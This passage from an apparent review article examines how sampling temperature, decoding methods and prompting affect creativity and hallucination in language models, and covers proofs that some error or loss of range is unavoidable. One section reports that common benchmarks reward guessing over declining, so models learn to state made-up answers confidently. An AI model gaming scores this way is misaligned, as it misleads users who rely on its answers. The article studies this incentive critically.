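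This test measured novelty as difference from one story by the same model, so a clichéd story could still score well. Some participants considered a story more novel simply because it switched genre, for instance to fantasy. The experiment used one prompt, one model and about five stories per temperature, so it could also have missed larger effects on other kinds of writing.

In a second test, the researchers generated 100 stories at each temperature and compared their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. On average, stories at higher temperatures were slightly less similar to the standard story, but the ranges overlapped greatly. A high temperature seems to produce an unusual story sooner, which helps someone who generates only a few. But it did not produce kinds of story that the model could never produce at a lower temperature.

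Later work mostly agrees. Psychologists distinguish divergent thinking, which produces many different ideas, from convergent thinking, which finds one that solves the problem. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) finds no visible link between temperature and convergent creativity. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) finds that temperature has no systematic effect on style either.

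Raising the temperature had a clearer benefit in chemistry. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model proposed more varied molecules with every increase from 0.25 to 1.5. The share that met the requirements fell noticeably only at 1.25 and 1.5. Unlike stories, proposed molecules can also be tested for validity.

In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) tested a similar Llama model on 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At 1.5 the text became incoherent. The number of tokens needed to make up 95% of the probability rose from about one to about 131, including many to which the model had assigned low probabilities before the temperature was applied.

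The sampling rule affects how soon this happens. According to *Top-H Decoding* (2025), when an automatic judge compared responses, a Llama model's win rate fell by 34% with top-p sampling as the temperature rose from 1 to 2, but by less than 4% with the paper's own sampling rule. As with min-p, a user might do just as well by choosing a lower temperature.

### Counting different correct answers

He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, conclude that creativity always comes with hallucination. They had four Llama models, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, answer each of 856 factual questions 50 times. Every question had at least three accepted answers. The hallucination score is the share of wrong answers. The creativity score is the number of different correct answers, after a program groups those with similar meanings. When they raised the temperature of an 8-billion-parameter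 model from 0.6 to 1.0, both scores rose.

This could happen without any deeper connection between creativity and error. Suppose a question has three correct answers, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, and three wrong answers with 0.05 each. On average, 50 attempts would give these results:

| Temperature | Wrong attempts | Different correct answers found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
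| 0.5 | 1.8% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 15% | 2.9 |

Raising the temperature spreads probability over all the less likely answers, right and wrong. This should raise both scores, the share of wrong attempts and the number of correct answers found, mainly on questions where the model's most probable answer is right. The definition doesn't guarantee that they rise together. If the most probable answer is wrong, with a probability of 0.4, and three correct ones have 0.2 each, moving the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers the share of wrong attempts from 100% to 40%, while the number of correct answers found rises from none to three.

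Wrong answers also add nothing to the creativity score. Deleting the wrong ones from the 50 answers would reduce the hallucination score to zero and leave the creativity score unchanged. The experiment shows that one setting raises both scores, but not that a model needs to hallucinate to be creative.

The definition also leaves out most of what people mean by creativity. Listing three accepted answers to a trivia question takes knowledge, not originality. He and colleagues accept that their definition is narrow and doesn't cover originality in open-ended tasks. They also report that larger models score higher on both measures, but their models come from three generations of Llama, so size isn't the only difference between them.

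Other researchers have tried to separate useful inventions from useless ones. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) divides hallucinations in scientific answers into "intelligent" and "defective" ones and finds no simple positive correlation between the two. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), 79 models answer the same 80 prompts, and the researchers score every answer for imagination and hallucination. An invention counts as imagination only if the prompt allows it. For example, a dragon would be allowed in a fairy tale but not in a biography.

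### Reducing hallucination without lowering the temperature

If creativity depended on hallucination, any method that reduced hallucination would also reduce creativity. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected this result when they tested three such methods at a fixed temperature of 1.

In *chain of verification*, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them, and revises the draft. In *retrieval*, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the three most relevant passages to the prompt.

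DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) changes the next-token probabilities and, unlike a lower temperature, can change which token is most probable. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and its next-token probabilities normally come from the last one. DoLa also computes them from an earlier layer, chosen because its predictions differ most from the final ones, and favours tokens whose probability has grown between the two. For example, the last layer might give Canberra 0.5, Sydney 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1, while the earlier layer gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing the last layer's figures by the earlier layer's and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.69, 0.22 and 0.09.

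The researchers tested these methods on two sets of tasks, NeoCoder and CS4. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems, with rules that forbid more and more of the usual techniques. Its divergent score is the share of a program's techniques that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. The CS4 tasks are to write stories that meet between 7 and 39 requirements, and the divergent score is the share of distinct word sequences. The table shows the relative change in each score, given as a range where it varied with the number of rules or requirements.

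| Model | Programs, verification | Programs, DoLa | Programs, retrieval | Stories, verification | Stories, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | up to +12.5% | −2.5% to −1% | −3% to +1.5% | +5% to +8% | down to −8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | down to −5% | +5% to +8% | −3% to −2% |
| Qwen-Coder, 7 billion | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | −0.5% to +1.5% | not tested | not tested |
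| Mistral, 7 billion | −3% to +2% | −2.5% to +3% | −2.5% to +2.5% | about +2% | −3% to −2% |

Verification raised divergent creativity in most models, and DoLa lowered it slightly. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, tested only on programs, divergent creativity fell by 1% or less with DoLa and rose by up to 3% with retrieval. Convergent creativity, which measures whether the programs work and the stories meet their requirements, hardly changed with any method.

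Banerjee and colleagues did not measure how much hallucination each method removed. Verification may have raised creativity while removing many errors or hardly any, so the results can't show how a given gain in accuracy affects creativity. They do show that methods designed to reduce hallucination don't all change creativity in the same direction.

NeoCoder's divergent creativity score counts an unusual technique even if the program fails, and the story score does not measure quality. The rise in creativity scores with verification might also come from the extra round of drafting, since the researchers did not test revision without the checking questions. Retrieval was unlikely to help because the program searched coding tutorials and documentation, while the problems were written as brief stories.

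To explain the loss with DoLa, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a program would be divergent. The classifiers did best on early layers, the ones DoLa subtracts. When the researchers strengthened the five layers most closely linked to divergence and weakened the five least closely linked, divergent scores rose and convergent scores did not fall. This supports their explanation, but they did not check whether the change brought back the errors DoLa is meant to remove.

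### Invented descriptions of molecules

In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direct benefit from false text. They gave language models the written code for a molecule, such as a possible drug, and asked for a description in plain English. Most descriptions agreed poorly with reference texts from a specialised model. The researchers then added each description to a yes-or-no question about the molecule, such as whether it stops HIV from reproducing.

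The score is how often a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" molecule above a randomly chosen "no" molecule, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives averages over five data sets for five of the seven models. The third column shows the best result from three sources of invented descriptions, and the fourth shows the result with facts from PubChem, a public chemical database.

| Model answering | Code only | Code and invented description | Code and PubChem facts |
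|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61.2% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 41.7% | 57.5% | 64.1% |
| Falcon3-Mamba, 7 billion | 44.1% | 53.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 55.3% | 56.1% |

The largest gain, almost 16 points for Llama 3.1, started from a score below chance. Reversing that model's answers would have raised its score to 58.3%, slightly more than the invented description did. For six of the seven models, accurate facts from PubChem worked better than the best invented description. The exception was Falcon, whose best score was close to chance.

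Yuan and colleagues suggest that false descriptions work like hypothetical cases that help a model to generalise. If so, descriptions with more invention might help more. When they raised the temperature of the model writing the descriptions from 0.1 to 0.9, the descriptions became less accurate, but the final scores stayed within three percentage points of one another and were highest at 0.1 and 0.5. The descriptions may help for reasons unrelated to their errors, such as by turning an unfamiliar code into words. The task was also classification, so the results provide little evidence about creative writing.

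### Similar answers despite random sampling

Random sampling doesn't guarantee varied ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each model answered every request 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, while unrelated texts score about 0.1 to 0.2.

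Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Min-p sampling at a temperature of 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of answer pairs still had similarities above 0.8.

Schaeffer, who also led the critique of min-p, argues with Miranda and colleagues in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that those figures exaggerate the sameness. Answers to one request share a subject and a format, so they score as far more similar than unrelated texts do, even if their ideas differ. Using the original answers, the researchers found that 20–32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues compared passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

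The models mostly used the same metaphor, comparing time to a river in 90% of the original answers from 43 models and in 81% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. People have also used this metaphor for a very long time. We don't know whether their answers would be more varied, because neither group has a usable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

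Raising the temperature is an imprecise way to reduce this kind of repetition. Suppose a model gives "river" a probability of 0.8 and four other images 0.05 each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would lower the probability of "river" to 0.5, but it would also flatten the probabilities throughout the sentence, including in places where only one word makes sense.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

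A prompt can target the idea without affecting the rest of the sentence. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 12 topics, keeping the temperature at 1. One asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to think of what most language models would write and then do something else. All five made the answers' embeddings more varied. Among answers that a language model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings.

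The evidence that the number of ideas increased is weaker. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that the language model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to about 40%. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

In *verbalized sampling*, a method proposed in 2025, the user asks the model for several answers at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. A program then picks one joke at random using the stated probabilities. The method requires no further training and no access to the model's own probabilities.

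The guide attributes the loss of variety to *typicality bias*. People who rate responses for preference training tend to favour familiar text, and training on their choices concentrates the model's probability on the most typical answer. *PRISM* (2026) also attributes the loss partly to training, and proposes a way to train models so that users can get varied answers when they want them. If this is right, raising the temperature addresses the loss of variety but not its cause. Asking for five jokes avoids the problem because a good response must then include more than the one typical joke.

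The stated probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions that have many. When the models could give up to 100 answers, these were the shares of the possible answers that they covered:

| Prompt | Llama, 8 billion | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
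| The same request, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original verbalized-sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Most of the variety therefore seems to come from asking for a list, at least on questions like these. The test measured coverage, so it can't show whether verbalized sampling produces better jokes or stories. Long lists also suit only requests with many good answers. Ivgi and colleagues found that when a question has few, models tend to fill the rest of the list with repeated or made-up answers.

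## Proofs that some error or some loss of range is unavoidable

Experiments can show that a particular filter or sampling setting has a drawback, but someone may later find a method that avoids it. A mathematical proof can show that no method avoids it, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Researchers have proved two such results about language models since 2023. One establishes a minimum error rate under certain conditions, and the other shows that avoiding invalid output may require losing some valid output.

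### Calibration

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. This takes little skill, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated too.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) extends the idea of calibration to language models. Suppose a model generates each of 100 statements with a probability of 0.2%, for a total of 20%. If the model is calibrated, those statements together also make up about 20% of the text it learned to imitate, though some may be more common than others. The definition applies to facts rather than tokens. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated word by word, but they mostly wrote gibberish.

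Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. If the model gave a group of likely statements too little total probability, scaling up their probabilities would reduce the training penalty, so further training should correct the mismatch. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

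### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. One of their examples is who ate what for lunch, where and when. They assume ideal conditions, in which the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, and the world never changes. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

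Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *MF* (the "monofact" rate) is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. Miscalibration ranges from 0, for a calibrated model, to 1. The third term is small if false statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones, and the last term is small if the training set is large.

Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many facts the data lack. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training set appear only once. A statement removed at random then has a 20% chance of being absent from the remaining data, so the next statement from the same source should be new about 20% of the time. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

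If 20% of real birthday statements are missing from the training data, a calibrated model must assign at least about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in the data. Since nearly all of these statements are false and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

The 2023 formula doesn't actually guarantee this for birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which cancels the whole 20%. It works better for lunches, which people can misreport in far more ways. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version deals with birthdays and also covers models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know":

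$$\text{error rate} \ge sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

In this formula, *sr* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of examples, and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. With 100 million examples, an *sr* of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With one million examples, the minimum is about 8%.

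Kalai and Vempala also show that calibration alone does not force an error rate above the monofact rate. They describe a program, useless as a language model, that memorises its training data, usually repeats a memorised fact, and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. If it picks unseen statements at the monofact rate, it is almost perfectly calibrated and its error rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

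The minimum error rate differs between kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala guess that half of all posts about lunch might be the only record of that lunch. If so, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches would be false. References to published papers usually appear many times, so the theorem does not explain Galactica's invented citations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The theorem also does not require errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

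### What the minimum means for filtering and temperature

Filtering out falsehoods can't lower this minimum, because the theorem already assumes that the training data contains none. Careless filtering can raise it. Suppose 1,000 birthday statements cover 200 people once and 400 people twice, so that the monofact rate is 20%. If a filter wrongly discards a tenth of the statements at random, about 180 of the people covered once remain, and about 72 of those covered twice are now covered only once. The monofact rate rises to about 28%, or 252 of the 900 remaining statements.

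Lowering the temperature can reduce errors below the minimum because it breaks calibration. Suppose a calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.1% to each of 800 statements it has seen and 0.0001% to each of 200,000 it has not. The unseen statements then have a total probability of 20%. If the temperature applied to whole statements, halving it from 1 to 0.5 would reduce that total to 0.025%. The model would make almost no errors, but it would also produce almost no statements that were not in its training data. Real programs apply the temperature token by token, so the effect would not match this calculation exactly.

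This works only if users leave the subject open. Suppose instead that they ask for the birthdays of 1,000 people. The model can answer correctly for 800 of them, but the other 200 are missing from its training data.

| Response to the 200 unknown birthdays | Right | Wrong | Declined | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date picked at random each time | 800.5 | 199.5 | 0 | Yes |
| One arbitrary date, always the same | 800.5 | 199.5 | 0 | No |
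| "I don't know" | 800 | 0 | 200 | No |

The second row shows what greedy decoding would produce. The theorem no longer guarantees errors in this case, but greedy decoding doesn't remove any. Declining to give a date removes them, but also breaks calibration, because the training text normally gives a date where this model gives none. Breaking calibration is therefore necessary to avoid these errors, but not sufficient.

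### Repeating examples on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models small enough to control. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on lists of facts about films. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This smaller rise is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

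They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. Repeating about 6% halved hallucination in some of the simple models. They also fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies, each with seven details, such as a birth date, a college and an employer. In one experiment with T5-Small, a small Google model, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Late in training, the researchers began showing the model a random 5% of the examples ten times as often. Hallucination in biographies the model wrote freely fell by about 40%.

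The change improved one kind of accuracy, but accuracy on direct questions stayed at roughly its earlier level, when it would have kept improving without the repetition.

The result depended on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, which has the same general design as most chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect in any of the models. The headline figure of 40% is therefore a poor guide to the likely effect on a chatbot.

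Some of the improvement may also come from a loss of variety. If 5% of the examples appear ten times each, they make up about 34% of the training data. A model that wrote about them in that proportion, and always correctly, would hallucinate about a third less even if it had learned nothing else. Miao and Kearns tracked four measures during fine-tuning, none of them diversity or coverage, but they warn that a model may keep bringing up the repeated facts. They compare this with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

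Miao and Kearns conclude that developers should not always remove duplicates from training data, but repetition may also reduce a model's rate of discovery. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) derives a similar minimum for this rate, again equal to the monofact rate minus an allowance for miscalibration. In the paper's experiments, repeating whole training sets improved discovery when few facts appeared only once, but a single pass through the data worked best when many did. The probability that a model assigns to unseen statements can thus produce useful new results as well as errors.

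### Writing an answer and judging one

Kalai and colleagues' more general proof also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. They compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. The test contains equal numbers of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and errors picked at random. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this test by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise.

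If *V* is the set of valid statements and *err*<sub>judge</sub> the share of the test that the model labels wrongly, then

$$\text{error rate in writing} \ge 2\,err_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof has a separate case for each kind of wrong label. If the model labels an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will sometimes write the error. If it labels 10% of all possible errors as valid, it writes them at least 10% of the time.

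The other kind of wrong label occurs when the model rejects a valid statement. Suppose such statements make up 20% of real text. A calibrated model must also place about 20% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that 20%, since each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| and there are relatively few of them, so the rest must go to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up only half the test.

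Birthdays are an example. If 20% of the valid statements in the test give the birthdays of people missing from the training data, the model assigns each of those birthdays a probability of only 1/365 and labels the statement invalid. Valid statements make up half the test, so the model is wrong on 10% of it. Doubling this gives an error rate of about 20% when the model generates text.

A model can also fail the test because its design is too limited. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't distinguish whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" came too early in the sentence. If both are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. More training data would not fix this, but a better model that uses more of the sentence could.

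### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain separately why errors survive the training that follows pretraining. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure scores better by guessing. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its guidelines "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

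Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions on which Phi-4's score had fallen, and report that the models declined to answer at very different rates. The last three columns of the table show the published results under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Lose 1 point per error | Lose 9 points per error |
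|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −651 |

The older o4-mini is slightly better by the usual measure, accuracy. The newer model gives two fewer right answers per 100 questions but 49 fewer wrong ones, a much better trade-off than in most of the relabelling experiments. Even so, a program that declined every question would score zero and beat both models if each error lost a point. This scoring is a little unfair because the models' instructions didn't mention a penalty.

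These models date from 2025 and differ in more than how often they guess, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had reported that the company's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, declined questions more often than its ordinary ones, and suggested that reasoning might help a model detect when it lacks the answer. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, declined only 1% of the questions.

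Kalai and colleagues propose scoring rules that deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, where *t* is the confidence threshold for answering. They want existing tests to state the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. A model could then adjust its answers to the threshold, and the same model could do best at every threshold. If the threshold isn't stated, a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be.

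The incentive exists, but the paper does not measure how much hallucination it causes. Measuring this would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them.

### Valid text without the full range

The second kind of proof concerns what a program can learn from examples at all, without regard to probabilities. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game with an infinite list of possible languages, where a language is a set of valid strings. An opponent secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the program must output a new one. It wins if, from some point on, everything it outputs is valid. Each language must be infinite, as *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, or the program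 could run out of new strings.

Gold and Angluin had earlier shown that a program often can't work out which language the opponent chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still win the game for every *countable* list of languages, meaning a list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A list of number sets shows how this is possible. The first "language" contains every positive whole number, the second every number except 1, the third every number except 2, and so on. A program that always picks the first language that fits the examples will always pick the set of all numbers, because that set fits any examples. If the secret language were "all except 7", the program could go on producing 7 forever.

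The program can win by never outputting the smallest number it has not yet seen. If 7 is invalid, the opponent will eventually show 1 to 6, and from then on the program will avoid 7. If every number is valid, the program still always leaves one out. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method forms a chain of languages that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and outputs strings from far down the chain. Once the true language is in the chain, every later language is a subset of it, so the output is valid, but it too may leave out part of the language.

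*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether the trade-off between validity and breadth was necessary. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) credits Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas's *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) with resolving the question for a large family of language models. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, for many kinds of language, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

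In the number game, for example, suppose the goal is a program that can eventually output every valid number and no invalid one. The opponent shows 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program can output all the remaining numbers. The program must eventually reach that point, because every number might be valid. The opponent then skips the next number, say 50, and continues from 51.

If 50 is invalid, the program must eventually rule it out. When it does, the opponent shows 50, continues until the program can again output every number, and then skips another one. If this repeats forever, the opponent shows every number, so all of them are valid, yet the program keeps ruling valid ones out. If the program never rules out a skipped number, the opponent can keep skipping it, and the program will remain able to output something invalid.

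The opponent's trick depends on showing only valid examples, because the program then has no way to distinguish an invalid number from one that hasn't been shown yet. With negative examples, the opponent would also have to state at some point whether 50 is valid. Choosing the first language that fits all the examples would then work for any countable list. Each wrong language ahead of the right one would eventually conflict with a labelled example, so the program would settle on the right language and could output all of it.

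This matters for filtering because a perfectly filtered training set contains only positive examples. A filter that deletes known falsehoods also discards the information that they are false. Rejected responses in preference training provide some negative examples, as do Raza and colleagues' labelled false claims. The game does not show how many such examples a real model would need.

### How far the proofs apply

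Full range is a very strict requirement in this game. A program fails if it omits a single number, but a chatbot doesn't need to be able to write every possible true sentence. The theorem also doesn't establish how much range a model must lose in general. The loss is tiny in the number game but could be large with other lists. Winning "in the limit" has no deadline, so a program could make errors for any finite length of time and still win.

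Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on errors relies on defining a fact as a statement that has some chance of appearing in the source of the training text, so a true statement that no one ever writes counts as a hallucination. They also assume that, given the training data, each unseen statement has the same average probability of appearing. If they assume only that each unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact, one of the error terms grows with the size of the training set, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound then becomes vacuous for large enough sets. Kalai and Vempala add that real documents, which contain many related facts, might allow a lower error rate than their mathematical model does.

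Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, those with only pretraining. A program could avoid them by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, using a calculator for sums, and otherwise outputting "I don't know", but it would not be very useful. Retrieval is a less drastic remedy, and Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports it even when the database is built from the training data. However, retrieval does not prevent a model from miscounting the letters in a word, and the usual tests still reward guessing when a search finds nothing.

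Kalai and Vempala also find no clear statistical reason why a summary must add facts missing from its article. A program that could reliably check summaries against their articles could discard any that contained unsupported statements. In practice, the main obstacle is therefore the quality of the checking program.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* claims that error is unavoidable much more broadly. Its first proof uses a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions, and defines the true answer to each question as something other than the output of the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong at least once. But because the true answers are defined to make the models fail, the proof doesn't show how often models are wrong about birthdays or medicine. A model that declines to answer also counts as wrong, because "I don't know" differs from the defined answer.

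The paper's formal statement that creativity and factuality are at odds is weaker still. It writes accuracy as *A*, creativity as *C*, the weight given to creativity as *α*, and the model's total capacity as *κ*, and assumes that

$$A + \alpha C = \kappa$$

Any increase in creativity reduces accuracy, but only because the equation fixes their sum. The paper proposes the equation as a natural framework and does not derive it from how models work. If the sum only had an upper limit, a model below that limit could improve on both. Banerjee and colleagues' experiments don't fit a fixed sum very well, since different methods of reducing hallucination moved creativity scores in different directions.

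The same section of the paper acknowledges that sampling widely need not make a story less correct. It says the difficulty is distinguishing cases where many continuations are acceptable from cases where the model lacks knowledge, as REAL sampling tries to do.

Text can go beyond the training data without being false. Kalai and Vempala give the example of 17 < 124,398, which perhaps no one had written down before. A model that has learned to compare numbers can produce it, and any number of similar statements, without error.
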